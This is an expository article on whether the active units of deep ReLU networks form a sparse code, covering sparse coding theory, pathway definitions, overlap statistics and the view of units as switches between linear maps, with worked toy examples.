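# Sparse coding as a description of deep ReLU networks: active neurons and their overlap within a class

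## Sparse codes, rectified units and active pathways

A rectified network is an artificial neural network whose units output either zero or a positive number. On any given input, many units output exactly zero and only the rest pass on a signal. Sparse coding, an idea from neuroscience and signal processing, describes an input, such as a small patch of a photograph, as a sum of a few patterns from a large stock. Because both involve a few non-zero numbers among many zeros, some researchers interpret the active (non-zero) units in a rectified network as a sparse code for the input. As evidence, they cite a report that inputs of the same class, such as pictures of cats, activate overlapping sets of units. Others regard the active units as switches, or think that a sparse code exists but that individual units do not carry it. Most of the direct measurements come from image classifiers of 2011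 to 2021, which are networks that sort pictures into labelled categories.

### Rectified units and active sets

A unit multiplies each output of the layer below by a learned weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias, to get a number z. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs max(0, z), which is z when z is positive and zero otherwise. A deep ReLU network stacks several layers of such units, and the forward pass is the computation from the input through all the layers to the output. In convolutional networks, the usual kind for images in those years, many units share one set of weights and apply it at different places in the image. Together these units form a channel.

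Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, presented the zeros as an advantage. They compared ReLUs with sigmoid units, whose outputs are near half their maximum when the weights are small, and with the brain, where, by the estimates they cited, 1 to 4% of neurons are active at the same time. A ReLU network starts out between the two, with about half of its hidden outputs exactly zero just after random initialisation, because z is about as likely to be negative as positive. A penalty on activity during training can raise the share of zeros.

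A layer of six units and two inputs, A and B, is enough to fix the vocabulary. The numbers are invented.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 | Unit 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A, z | 1.2 | −0.4 | 0.7 | −2.0 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Input A, output | 1.2 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Input B, z | 0.9 | −1.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Input B, output | 0.9 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

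A unit is active if its output is above zero for a given input, and the active set is the set of all such units. Suppose that, out of six units, units 1, 3 and 5 are active for input A, and units 1, 3 and 4 are active for input B. An activation pattern is the active set written as a string of ones and zeros, here 101010 for A and 101100 for B. Density is the fraction of units that are active, which is 0.5 for both inputs. A sparse activation pattern has low density.

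The pattern leaves out the size of each output. Unit 3 outputs 0.7 for A and 0.2 for B, but its entry in the pattern is 1 for both. Patterns can still distinguish many inputs. Six units allow 64 patterns, 20 of which have exactly three units on, whereas a layer that switched on one unit at a time could produce only six. Glorot and his co-authors saw sparse codes as a compromise, with more capacity than a code that uses one unit per thing and less entanglement than a code in which every unit responds to everything.

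### Sparse coding

Sparse coding starts from the aim of rebuilding the input. Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), assumed that an image patch is a weighted sum of basic patterns. Later writers call the patterns atoms and the whole collection a dictionary. Olshausen and Field looked for the dictionary and the weights that together make this cost small:

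cost = Σ (patch − rebuilt patch)² + λ Σ S(a/σ)

The first sum, over the pixels, measures how badly the weighted atoms reproduce the patch. The second, over the atoms, penalises every weight a that differs from zero. The constant λ sets how much reconstruction error is accepted for a gain in sparseness, and σ is a scale. Three choices of the penalty S, |x|, log(1 + x²) and −exp(−x²), gave much the same results. Among sets of weights with equal variance, all three favour the set with the fewest non-zero entries. During learning, the algorithm alternates between finding the best weights for each patch with the atoms held fixed and adjusting the atoms slightly to reduce the remaining error, averaged over many patches.

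They ran this with 192 atoms on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of scenery in the American northwest, for about 400,000 presentations and without labels. Most of the atoms were confined to a small part of the patch, oriented in a particular direction and tuned to a particular scale. Simple cells in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical stage of vision, respond to patterns of this kind. The match was good but not exact, because the atoms had an average bandwidth of 1.1 octaves, against roughly 1.5 for the cells. Principal components analysis, which finds only the directions of greatest variance, produced patterns spread over the whole patch. The result concerns the spatial properties of one early stage, and Olshausen and Field listed direction selectivity and the later visual areas as still unexplained.

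Engineers have since restated the problem in matrix form. Papyan, Romano and Elad (2016), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Analyzed via Convolutional Sparse Coding*, write the input as a dictionary matrix times a vector with few non-zero entries. The atoms with non-zero weights are the support of the code, and a pursuit is an algorithm that looks for the code given the dictionary. Basis pursuit replaces the count of non-zero weights, which is hard to minimise, with the sum of their absolute values. Thresholding, which is much cruder and has weaker guarantees, takes the inner product of the input with every atom and keeps the large ones.

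In a 1997 sequel, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field focused on dictionaries with more atoms than the input has effective dimensions. Atoms in such a dictionary overlap, and several may fit the same edge about equally well. Their procedure makes these atoms compete, so that a weight on one lowers the weight on its neighbour, whereas a single round of thresholding has no such competition.

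A sparse code in the full sense needs both many zeros and a dictionary that turns the few non-zero numbers back into something close to the input. If a layer has random weights and every unit has a strongly negative bias, hardly any unit will be active, but the few non-zero activations may be useless for rebuilding the input. A code can also have a dictionary but lack the exact zeros that ReLUs produce. The 1996 code is an example, because its penalty, log(1 + x²), is flat at zero and so pushes coefficients close to zero, usually without making them exactly zero.

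The term "sparse coding" is not always reserved for codes that reconstruct the input from a dictionary. In their 2004 review, *Sparse coding of sensory inputs*, Olshausen and Field use it for the strategy of representing sensory information with a small number of active neurons at any moment. A ReLU layer with few active units could fit that description without having a dictionary. A classifier's training objective rewards correct labels and has no term for reconstructing the input, so the claim that a trained classifier has such a dictionary needs evidence.

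### What counts as a pathway

Much of the evidence concerns pathways rather than single layers. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh et al., 2021) defines a pathway as a union of paths from input to output, which forms a smaller network inside the network. The word "pathway" covers at least three different selections of units, and a figure for one is weak evidence about the others.

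To see how they differ, we can connect the six-unit layer to a single output with weights of 0.1 from unit 1, 2.0 from unit 3 and −1.0 from unit 5. For input A, the output is 0.12 + 1.4 − 0.3 = 1.22. The *active pathway* includes every unit that is on, which here means units 1, 3 and 5.

A *contribution pathway* keeps the units that affect the output most. Switching off unit 1 changes the output by 0.12, unit 3 by 1.4 and unit 5 by 0.3, so unit 3 ranks first, even though unit 1 has the largest activation. In a deep network this test would take one run per unit, so Khakzar and his co-authors estimate the change instead. They multiply each activation by the gradient of the output with respect to it, or by the average of that gradient as the activation rises from zero to its actual value. Both scores are zero for an inactive unit, so a contribution pathway with a cut-off above zero contains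 only active units.

A *pruning pathway* is the smallest group of units that preserves the network's output when the other units are removed. In *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths* (2018), Wang, Su and colleagues look for this group one image at a time. They multiply each channel's output by a non-negative number, called a gate, and adjust the gates over 30 steps to shrink them towards zero while keeping the prediction close to the original. In VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, about 13.5% of the channels remained on average, and the top prediction did not change.

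The 13.5% figure is the share of channels kept, not a density, and the method may rescale the channels it keeps. In the toy layer, unit 3 alone with a gate of 0.87 reproduces the output of 1.22 almost exactly, so the pathway leaves out units 1 and 5 even though both were active. In a deep network, removing one unit changes the input to later units and can switch on units that were off for the original input, so a pruning pathway may contain units from outside the active set. Papers also differ in what they mean by "sparsity". Wang and colleagues use it for the share they keep, while Khakzar and colleagues cite the same result as about 87% sparsity, the share removed.

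### Overlap and its chance value

The Jaccard index measures how much two sets overlap. It is the number of units in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them, and it ranges from 0 for sets with no units in common to 1 for identical sets. Inputs A and B both activate units 1 and 3, and together they activate units 1, 3, 4 and 5, so their index is 2/4 = 0.5.

Whether 0.5 is a lot depends on density. Suppose each unit in a layer of n units is active with probability p, independently for the two inputs. A given unit is then active for both with probability p², and for at least one with probability 2p − p². The expected counts are np² and n(2p − p²), and dividing one by the other gives

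chance overlap = p/(2 − p)

This ratio is 0.05 at p = 0.1, 0.33 at p = 0.5 and 0.82 at p = 0.9. It is one average divided by another, which here equals the average ratio exactly, given a suitable convention for two empty sets, though usually it is only an approximation. Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019) proved this in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*, for ecologists who compare where species occur. Their general formula, for sets of densities p and q, is pq/(p + q − pq).

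The significance of an overlap also depends on the size of the layer. Half of all possible sets of three units out of six share at least two units with the active set of input A, so the overlap of 0.5 in the example could easily arise by chance. In a layer of 512 independent units at density 0.5, the large-sample variance that Chung and colleagues derive gives the index a standard deviation of about 0.017. An overlap of 0.5 would then be nearly ten standard deviations above chance.

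Real units violate the formula's assumptions in a way that makes claims of overlap look stronger than they are. The formula gives every unit the same p, but in a trained network some units may be active for almost every input and others for almost none. If half the units fire with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.1, the average density is still 0.5, but two unrelated inputs will overlap by about 0.69 instead of 0.33. A high index for two cats therefore means little without the index for a cat and a lorry in the same layer for comparison.

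### The claim and the rival readings

In their introduction, Khakzar and colleagues write that deep rectified networks encode the input in a sparse set of active neurons, and that inference in these networks "can be deemed as a pursuit algorithm for sparse coding". They liken this to the way biological neurons encode information, and add that the pathways of active neurons "overlap significantly for inputs of a given class".

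The paragraph cites different work for each part of its view. For the small number of active units, it cites Glorot and colleagues, who discuss true zeros but make no claim about a dictionary that rebuilds the input. For pursuit, it cites Papyan and colleagues and a 2018 follow-up by Sulam and others, and here "sparse coding" has its full sense. For the comparison with the brain, it cites the 2004 review, which uses the term more loosely. For the overlap, it cites *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Yu, Qin and Chen, 2018), which uses activations and gradients to select units for whole classes. The paragraph is background to a paper about something else, so it would be unfair to read it as a worked-out theory. But its view requires all the parts to be true of the same networks, and the citations do not establish that.

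Researchers hold three competing views of what the active units are. Papyan and colleagues treat the forward pass as a pursuit, with the active units in each layer as the support of a sparse code. The second view treats active units as switches that select which linear function the network applies to the input. Glorot and colleagues had already expressed this idea when they remarked that computation is linear once the input has fixed the active subset. The third view holds that the sparse code lies in directions, meaning patterns of activation across many units. On this view, a network can store more features than it has units, and a count of active units does not capture the code.

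Five questions divide them:

1. How few units are active for one input? The pursuit view needs low density. Switches can work at any density, and a code in directions is compatible with units that are nearly all on.
2. How far do inputs of one class share active units, compared with chance and with inputs of other classes?
3. Do selected pathways show what the network used to reach its output, or can a method find a small pathway that reproduces the output by other means?
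4. Does the overlap come from the labels or from shared parts of the input? Glorot and colleagues expected a code that is sparse and robust to keep roughly the same active set under small changes to the input. Two similar pictures might then overlap whatever their labels.
5. Do trained networks meet the conditions under which sparse-coding theory guarantees that a pursuit finds the right support? The guarantees depend on how many atoms are in use and how much the atoms resemble one another, and both are measurable once someone has said what the dictionary is.

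## The view that a forward pass computes a sparse code

In this view, a ReLU layer computes which parts make up its input. Each unit's weights describe one part, its bias sets how strongly that part must be present for the unit to turn on, and the active units correspond to the parts found. How much this explains about a given network depends on whether the inputs to each layer really are sums of a few such parts.

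### One layer, with atoms at right angles

Take an input x and a dictionary D with the atoms as its columns. Non-negative sparse coding looks for the weights a, none of them below zero, that make this cost as small as possible:

cost = ½‖x − Da‖² + λ Σ aᵢ

Apart from constants, this is Olshausen and Field's cost with |x| as the penalty.

Bowren (2021), in *A Sparse Coding Interpretation of Neural Networks and Theoretical Implications*, solves this for orthonormal atoms, which have length one and stand at right angles to each other. Multiplying out the square normally leaves terms that mix the weights of different atoms. For orthonormal atoms these terms are zero, so the cost splits into a constant and one separate piece per atom:

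½aᵢ² − (cᵢ − λ)aᵢ

Here cᵢ is the inner product of atom i with the input, or their correlation for short. Each piece is a parabola with its lowest point at aᵢ = cᵢ − λ. If that number is positive, it is the best weight. If it is negative, the best permitted weight is zero. For all the atoms together,

a = max(0, Dᵀx − λ)

This is a ReLU layer whose weights are the atoms and whose bias is −λ. With λ = 0.5, an atom with correlation 1.2 gets a weight of 0.7. An atom with correlation 0.3 gets a weight of 0, because using it would reduce the reconstruction error by less than it would increase the penalty.

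Real networks have a different bias for each unit, and Bowren matches this by giving each atom its own λ. In the probabilistic version of the model, an atom's λ is the variance of the image noise divided by the atom's expected weight. An atom that usually contributes little therefore needs stronger evidence to get a nonzero weight. Both quantities are positive, so λ is positive and the bias must be negative. A positive bias would correspond to a negative penalty, which rewards large weights, and Bowren concludes that the interpretation does not hold for positive biases. With a bias of zero, the formula still produces zeros, but only because weights cannot be negative.

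Requiring the atoms to be at right angles is a stronger restriction. A patch of 12 by 12 pixels has 144 dimensions, so it allows at most 144 orthonormal atoms, whereas sparse coding usually uses more atoms than dimensions. When Bowren trained orthonormal dictionaries on such patches of natural images, many atoms looked like the localised, oriented patterns of ordinary sparse coding. Once the number of atoms passed a little over half the number of dimensions, others looked like fine-grained noise and probably added little. Bowren sees no good reason to assume orthogonality in a network. Training also worked, at a slower rate, without the step that forced the atoms back to right angles.

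So far the atoms serve only to rebuild the input. Bowren connects them with classification by putting logistic regression, a standard classifier, on top of the sparse coding layers and choosing atoms and thresholds to predict the label. The result has the same forward pass and training objective as a convolutional network without normalisation or pooling (the step that summarises neighbouring outputs). The rule for computing the weights comes from reconstruction, while the atoms come from classification. The two are therefore compatible in theory, but this leaves open whether atoms that are good for telling classes apart are also good for rebuilding images.

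### Three atoms that overlap

If atoms are not at right angles, the mixed terms stay in the cost. The best weight for one atom then depends on the weights of the others, and no general formula gives the solution. Papyan and colleagues therefore treat the ReLU as an approximation. They note that max(0, c − β) is a standard operation in signal processing, the non-negative soft threshold, which sets every correlation below β to zero and subtracts β from the rest. It exactly solves an easier problem, finding a sparse non-negative vector close to the correlations rather than one that rebuilds the input. They also show that excluding negative weights does not reduce the model's expressive power, because a weight of −2 on an atom equals a weight of 2 on its negative, and a dictionary can contain both the atom and its negative.

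Three atoms in the plane are enough to show how good the approximation is. Atoms 1 and 2 are at right angles, and atom 3 lies between them, closer to atom 2.

| | Atom 1: (1, 0) | Atom 2: (0, 1) | Atom 3: (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input (0.6, 0.8), correlation | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Output at threshold 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Output at threshold 0.7 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Input (1, 1), correlation | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
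| Output at threshold 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The first input is atom 3 with a weight of 1. Atom 2 has a correlation of 0.8 with the input only because it resembles atom 3. Any threshold between 0.8 and 1 selects the right atom, but a threshold of 0.7 wrongly adds atom 2. A threshold of 0.9 still gives atom 3 a weight of 0.1 instead of 1, because thresholding subtracts 0.9 from each correlation it keeps. Signal-processing engineers would correct this with a second step that refits the weights of the chosen atoms by least squares. Papyan and colleagues note that current networks have no such step.

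A network also has to use the same biases for every input. Halving the first input lowers the correlations to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, so a threshold of 0.9 leaves every unit off. At that threshold, the layer isolates atom 3 only when that atom's weight is between 0.9 and 1.125.

For the input (1, 1), the problem comes from the dictionary, so a better algorithm would not fix it. The input equals atom 1 plus atom 2. It also equals 0.25 times atom 1 plus 1.25 times atom 3 and, if negative weights are allowed, 1.67 times atom 3 minus 0.33 times atom 2. No single atom can produce the input, so all three codes are as sparse as possible, and the input doesn't determine which pair generated it. A threshold of 0.9 turns on all three units.

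### The multi-layer model

Papyan and colleagues turn this into a theory of deep networks by applying the same idea to the codes themselves. They assume that an input X comes from a chain of dictionaries and codes:

X = D₁G₁, G₁ = D₂G₂, …, G₍K−1₎ = D_K G_K

Every code G is sparse. G₁ is both the sparse code of the image over the first dictionary and the signal that the second dictionary must represent. The dictionaries are convolutional, with a small number of filters copied to every position. The theory also covers fully connected layers, as the special case of filters that span the whole input.

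Substituting one equation into the next gives X = D₁D₂G₂, so the image is also a sparse combination of the columns of D₁D₂. Each column is a fixed combination of a few neighbouring first-layer atoms, which Papyan and colleagues call a molecule. In *Theoretical Foundations of Deep Learning via Sparse Representations* (2018), Papyan, Romano and colleagues compare the model to the human body, which can be described as a combination of atoms, molecules, cells, tissues or body parts. Their example is a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset. A three-layer model can build the digit from 209 atoms in the first dictionary, 47 molecules in the product of the first two, or ten larger parts in the product of all three.

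To recover the codes from an image, the simplest method is to threshold one layer at a time:

estimate of G₁ = max(0, D₁ᵀX − β₁)

estimate of G₂ = max(0, D₂ᵀ(estimate of G₁) − β₂)

A two-layer ReLU network with weights W and biases b computes max(0, W₁ᵀX + b₁) and then applies max(0, W₂ᵀ( · ) + b₂) to the result. Replacing W with the dictionaries D and b with the negative thresholds −β gives the procedure that Papyan and colleagues call layered thresholding, and they conclude that the forward pass is a pursuit for their model. Their basic version has one threshold per layer where a network has many biases, but it could use a separate threshold for each entry. Their atoms have length one and trained filters need not, but dividing a unit's weights and bias by the same positive number only rescales its output and doesn't change whether the unit is active. They leave pooling for later work.

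The match extends to training. The model's learning problem is to choose dictionaries so that a simple classifier can predict the label from the deepest code. If layered thresholding computes that code, the problem is identical to training a convolutional network. The 2018 review also assumes that labels depend on the codes in a linearly separable way, so that a better estimate of the codes means better classification.

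The equivalence follows from the formulas alone, so it holds for networks with random weights as well as trained ones. Any layer's weights can be called a dictionary, but this doesn't show that the inputs are sparse sums over that dictionary, and the theory is informative only if they are, at least approximately. In the review, Papyan and colleagues write that images are clearly not made of atoms and that models of data are almost always wrong. They also repeat a remark by their colleague Ron Kimmel, who compared the search for a theory of deep learning to a magic mirror in which every researcher sees himself. They think a model should be trusted if it works, and their short answer to doubters is "We tried it, and it works!", referring to the success of sparse models in image and signal processing tasks such as removing noise and filling in missing regions.

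### When thresholding finds the right atoms

If the inputs follow the model, the theory gives conditions under which a forward pass will find the correct active set. These conditions use two measures. The mutual coherence μ of a dictionary with unit-length atoms is the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms. It is 0 for orthonormal atoms and 0.8 for the three atoms in the plane. The local sparsity k is the largest number of non-zero weights on atoms that touch any one small patch of the signal. It replaces the total number of non-zero weights.

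The local count matters because the older theory, which counted non-zero weights over the whole signal, is almost useless for convolutional dictionaries. The 2018 review gives an example with two filters of length 200. Their coherence is at least about 0.035, so the classical condition guarantees success only for signals with at most seven non-zero weights, however long the signal is. The local count applies the same kind of condition to each neighbourhood, so the permitted total grows with the signal's length.

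The first theorem concerns uniqueness. If every layer satisfies

k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

then an input has only one set of codes that stays within this limit. Two different codes for the same signal differ by a combination of atoms that adds up to zero, and with coherence μ such a cancellation takes at least 1 + 1/μ atoms. If both codes use fewer than half that number, they cannot differ. For the three atoms in the plane, the bound is 1.125, so it covers codes with one atom. That is why (0.6, 0.8) has a unique sparsest code while (1, 1) is free to have several. The proof for many layers takes them in order: once G₁ is settled, it serves as the known signal for the second layer.

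A unique code exists, then, but a crude algorithm may miss it. To see when thresholding works, consider the worst case for one layer. Write s and L for the smallest and largest non-zero weights in absolute value, and ε for the size of the noise in a patch. An atom that belongs to the code has a correlation of at least s, less what the other k − 1 atoms and the noise can take away:

s − (k − 1)μL − ε

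An atom that does not belong can still reach a correlation of

kμL + ε

because it resembles all k atoms that do. A threshold that separates the two groups exists whenever the first number is larger than the second, and rearranging gives the condition of Papyan and colleagues:

k < ½(1 + (1/μ)(s/L)) − (1/μ)(ε/L)

With k = 1, s = L = 1, μ = 0.8 and no noise, the threshold must lie between 0.8 and 1, as in the example.

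| Coherence μ | Smallest to largest weight, s/L | Noise to largest weight, ε/L | Bound on k | Atoms allowed per neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 1.125 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 5.5 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0 | 5.5 | 5 |

A large difference between the weights hinders recovery as much as coherence does. A weak part is hard to detect next to a strong one, because the strong part can contribute more to the wrong units than the weak part contributes to its own. Papyan and colleagues say that this is a known weakness of thresholding, though a worst-case analysis may exaggerate it. They suspect that batch normalisation, a common step that rescales activations during training, is related to the problem, but leave that for future work.

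If the condition holds in every layer and the thresholds lie in the right range, the estimated codes have exactly the right supports at every depth. Their weights are still off. For the soft threshold, the error in a patch of the code at layer i is at most

εᵢ = √p (εᵢ₋₁ + μ(k − 1)L + β)

where p is the largest number of non-zero weights in a patch of that code, and μ, k, L and β belong to layer i. The three terms in the bracket are the error inherited from the layer before, the interference between atoms, and the threshold itself. For the input (0.6, 0.8), the first two are zero and β is 0.9, which is exactly how far the output of 0.1 fell short. The next layer then receives this error as noise, even if the original image was clean. Since the threshold must exceed the noise plus the interference, the bound at least doubles from one layer to the next.

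A hard threshold, which leaves the surviving values unchanged, would avoid the last term and has a better guarantee. Papyan and colleagues suggest that networks use the ReLU anyway because the jump in a hard threshold makes training harder. They prove their theorem for a two-sided soft threshold, which keeps strongly negative correlations as well as strongly positive ones. An ordinary ReLU discards the negative ones, but the argument above still works for it if the true weights are non-negative in every layer, which is an extra assumption about the data.

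Papyan and colleagues checked the theorem on artificial signals constructed to obey the model. They used three layers, each with one filter at many positions, chose filters with coherence of 0.0043 or less, and gave the deepest code between 20 and 66 non-zero entries of 1 or −1. Layered thresholding found the correct support every time. The errors in the weights grew with depth, as the bound predicts, but grew more slowly when the thresholds were better chosen. The test confirms the theorem in favourable conditions but doesn't show whether trained networks meet the bounds.

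Papyan and colleagues' theorem concerns the distance between the network's activations and the codes that produced the input. They distinguish this result from a more ordinary kind of stability that any ReLU network has. Because such a network is a chain of linear steps and ReLUs, a small change in its input causes a limited change in its activations.

### Basis pursuit in every layer

The theory leads its authors to criticise the forward pass. It never recovers the exact codes, even from clean inputs that have unique ones, and it struggles when weights differ in size. As a replacement they propose layered basis pursuit, which solves a full sparse coding problem in each layer before moving to the next. The code for a layer is the G that minimises

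½‖(previous code) − DG‖² + ξ × (sum of the absolute weights in G)

A standard way to solve this problem starts with all weights at zero and updates them in rounds. Each round rebuilds the signal from the current weights, subtracts this reconstruction from the signal, correlates the remainder with every atom, adds a fraction of the result to the weights, and applies a soft threshold. In the first round the weights are zero, so the remainder is the whole signal. With a full step size and a non-negative soft threshold, the first round is therefore an ordinary ReLU layer.

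In the later rounds overlapping atoms compete, as they do in Olshausen and Field's procedure. For the input (0.6, 0.8) and a penalty of 0.1, one ReLU step turns on all three units, with outputs of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If the loop continues with a suitably small step, the weights of atoms 1 and 2 gradually fall to zero and the weight of atom 3 settles at 0.9. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the weight of atom 3 approaches its true value of 1. For the input (1, 1), basis pursuit selects 0.25 of atom 1 and 1.25 of atom 3, because these weights add up to 1.5, against 2 for each of the other two codes. This code is consistent with the input, but it would be wrong if the input had been made from atoms 1 and 2.

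Without noise, layered basis pursuit finds the exact codes whenever k < ½(1 + 1/μ) in each layer, the same condition that makes them unique. With noise, the guarantee requires k < ⅓(1 + 1/μ), and the algorithm then picks no false atoms and finds every atom whose weight is large enough. Unlike the condition for thresholding, these conditions don't depend on the ratio of smallest to largest weight. In artificial five-layer signals where this ratio was low, layered basis pursuit found the full supports and thresholding failed.

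Errors still build up with depth. At each layer, the bound multiplies the noise by 7.5 times the square root of the number of non-zero weights in a patch. With four non-zero weights per patch, the noise is multiplied by 3,375 after three layers, so the guarantee is of little use unless the noise is tiny.

Layered basis pursuit can be written as a deeper network in which each layer becomes a block of several steps that share weights. Skip connections carry the signal forward so that each step can compute the part that the current code does not reproduce. The algorithm with the good guarantees is therefore different from the plain forward pass. Papyan and colleagues remark that this structure resembles, though not exactly, residual networks, which also have skip connections and had recently set records in image recognition. They present the resemblance as a sign that the theory can suggest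 designs.

### Making the layers agree

Working layer by layer also tends to produce inconsistent codes. The estimate of G₁ contains errors, so it usually does not equal D₂ times the estimate of G₂, and no signal in the model then has exactly those codes. To avoid this, Sulam, Papyan and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Layer Convolutional Sparse Modeling*, look for the signal closest to the input that satisfies all the equations and sparsity limits at once. They call this a projection onto the model.

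Their algorithm runs in the opposite direction to a forward pass. It first finds the deepest code, using the product of all the dictionaries, and then obtains each shallower code by multiplication: G₂ = D₃G₃, G₁ = D₂G₂. The codes agree by construction. For the exact solution of the projection problem, the squared error in the code at any layer is at most

4E²/(1 − (2k − 1)μ)

where E is the size of the noise in the input and μ is now the coherence of the product of the dictionaries up to that layer. With k = 3 and μ = 0.1 the error is at most about 2.8 times the noise, at layer two or at layer twenty. For the practical algorithm, Sulam and colleagues prove somewhat different bounds, which are tightest for the deepest code and loosen towards the input.

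Sulam and colleagues then ask whether any signals fit the model. With random dictionaries, none do. Suppose the entries of D₂ are drawn at random from a normal distribution. Even if G₂ has only one or two non-zero weights, every entry of D₂G₂ is then also a random number, and the probability that any of them is exactly zero is zero. G₁ therefore cannot be sparse, whatever G₂ is. They conclude that the dictionaries after the first must themselves consist mostly of zeros. This goes well beyond requiring few active units, because it constrains the network's weights.

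Such dictionaries have to be learned. Sulam and colleagues alternate between finding the deepest code of each training image and adjusting the dictionaries to reduce the reconstruction error, with a penalty on the number of non-zero entries in every dictionary after the first. On MNIST, they trained three layers with 32, 128 and 1,024 filters and tuned the penalty so that the deepest code of an image had roughly 15 non-zero weights. The second dictionary was 99% zeros and the third 99.8%. The first-layer atoms were small edges and blobs, which the second layer combined into slightly more complex edges. The third-layer atoms looked like whole digits or pieces of them. Coherence often fell with depth, probably because two large shapes are less alike than two short edges in neighbouring positions. Lower coherence improves the bounds.

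This is the best evidence in this line of work that a multi-layer sparse code of real images can exist, but it comes from a model trained to reconstruct digits, without labels and with explicit pressure towards zeros, not from a classifier. The figures of 209 atoms, 47 molecules and ten parts come from the same kind of model.

The repair also weakens the claim that a forward pass computes a sparse code. Sulam and colleagues note that if a single thresholding step finds the deepest code, their model becomes a convolutional network with only one ReLU, at the last layer. The earlier layers are linear, and the zeros in the intermediate codes come from the sparse dictionaries. An ordinary deep network has a ReLU in every layer, so its forward pass is not the pursuit for the version of the model whose codes fit together. Reading its active units as a sparse code therefore means accepting codes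 that agree only approximately.

### Units as detectors of parts

The view appeals to people who want to understand what a network has computed because it gives each unit a meaning they can look at. In the first layer, a unit's atom is its filter. Multiplying a deeper unit's atom by the dictionaries below it produces a picture, such as a stroke or most of a digit in the MNIST model. The active set is then a list of parts. At the deepest level of that model, the list for one digit has ten entries out of 1,024, short enough for a person to inspect, and the size of each weight indicates how much of the part is present. Inputs of one class that share parts should also share active units.

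On this view, the units that are off also carry information about the input. If the third-layer code is correct, the other 1,014 parts are absent from the digit. In the three-atom layer with a threshold of 0.9, the unit for atom 2 is off even though the input (0.6, 0.8) closely resembles that atom. This zero is correct because atom 3 accounts for the whole input. Outside the conditions of the theorems, a zero means only that a correlation fell below a threshold. For example, if the same input is halved, the unit for atom 3 is off too, even though atom 3 is still the only atom present.

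## The view that active units are switches between linear maps

If active units are only switches, a unit can turn on without standing for anything in the input.

### One pattern, one matrix

A ReLU's output equals z times a gate, which is 1 if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Once the gates are fixed, the rest of the network is linear. Take a network with two inputs, three hidden units and no biases, with invented weights:

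z₁ = x₁ − x₂, z₂ = x₁ + x₂, z₃ = −x₁ + 2x₂

The network's output is 2h₁ + h₂ − h₃, where h = max(0, z).

| Input | z₁, z₂, z₃ | Activation pattern | Linear function | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 2, 4, −1 | 110 | 3x₁ − x₂ | 8 |
| (3, 2) | 1, 5, 1 | 111 | 4x₁ − 3x₂ | 6 |
| (1, 3) | −2, 4, 5 | 011 | 2x₁ − x₂ | −1 |

For the input (3, 1), unit 3 is off, so the output is 2(x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂) = 3x₁ − x₂. The same formula holds for every input with the pattern 110, that is, wherever x₂ is between −x₁ and x₁/2.

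In *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks*, Alexandr and Montúfar (2025) write the general two-layer case as the matrix product W₂ diag(A) W₁. W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices, and diag(A) is a diagonal matrix with the activation pattern on its diagonal, so it sets the rows of W₁ that belong to inactive units to zero. Each further layer adds another weight matrix and another diagonal matrix to the product, and biases add a constant. The linear functions for different patterns are related because they share weights. In the table, turning on unit 3 subtracts that unit's z, which changes 3x₁ − x₂ to 4x₁ − 3x₂.

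This description is exact for every ReLU network, including one with random weights, but it leaves out what the units respond to. *REALM* (2026) still uses it, grouping inputs by their activation patterns, with one linear model for each pattern.

### The output as a sum over active paths

Multiplying out the matrices gives a sum with one term per path. A path runs from one input through one unit in each hidden layer to the output, and it is active if all its units are on. Its contribution is the input value times the weights along the path. For the input (3, 1), the four active paths contribute 6 and −2 through unit 1, and 3 and 1 through unit 2, for a total of 8.

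In *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020) arrange these terms in two vectors. The path feature has one entry per path, equal to the input value if the path is active and zero if not. The path value holds the product of the weights along each path. The network's output is the inner product of these vectors, which separates the gates from the weights.

The number of paths grows very quickly. One of their networks takes MNIST images of 784 pixels and has four hidden layers of 128 units, so it has 784 × 128⁴, or about 210 billion, paths to each output. If half the units in every layer are on, only one path in sixteen is active. A small share of active paths can therefore occur with a density of 0.5.

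Recent papers don't all define a path the same way. *GLAI* (2025), which aims to speed up training, uses the definition above. In *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025), a path may contain several units from one layer and none from another, though it still counts as active only if all its units are on.

### Similarity by shared paths

The inner product of two inputs' path features is the neural path kernel, a measure of how similar the two inputs are to the network. Lakshminarayanan and Singh show that it splits into two factors:

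kernel = (inner product of the inputs) × (paths from any one input node that are active for both)

*Half-Space Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2024) states that, in a fully connected network, the second factor is the product over layers of the number of active units the two inputs share. In the example, (3, 1) and (1, 3) have an inner product of 6 and share only unit 2, so the kernel is 6 × 1 = 6.

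Multiplying the overlap across layers magnifies small differences. Suppose a network has four hidden layers and each input turns on 50 units per layer. Two inputs that share 40 of the 50 in every layer share 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of their active paths. Two inputs that share 25 in every layer share about 6%.

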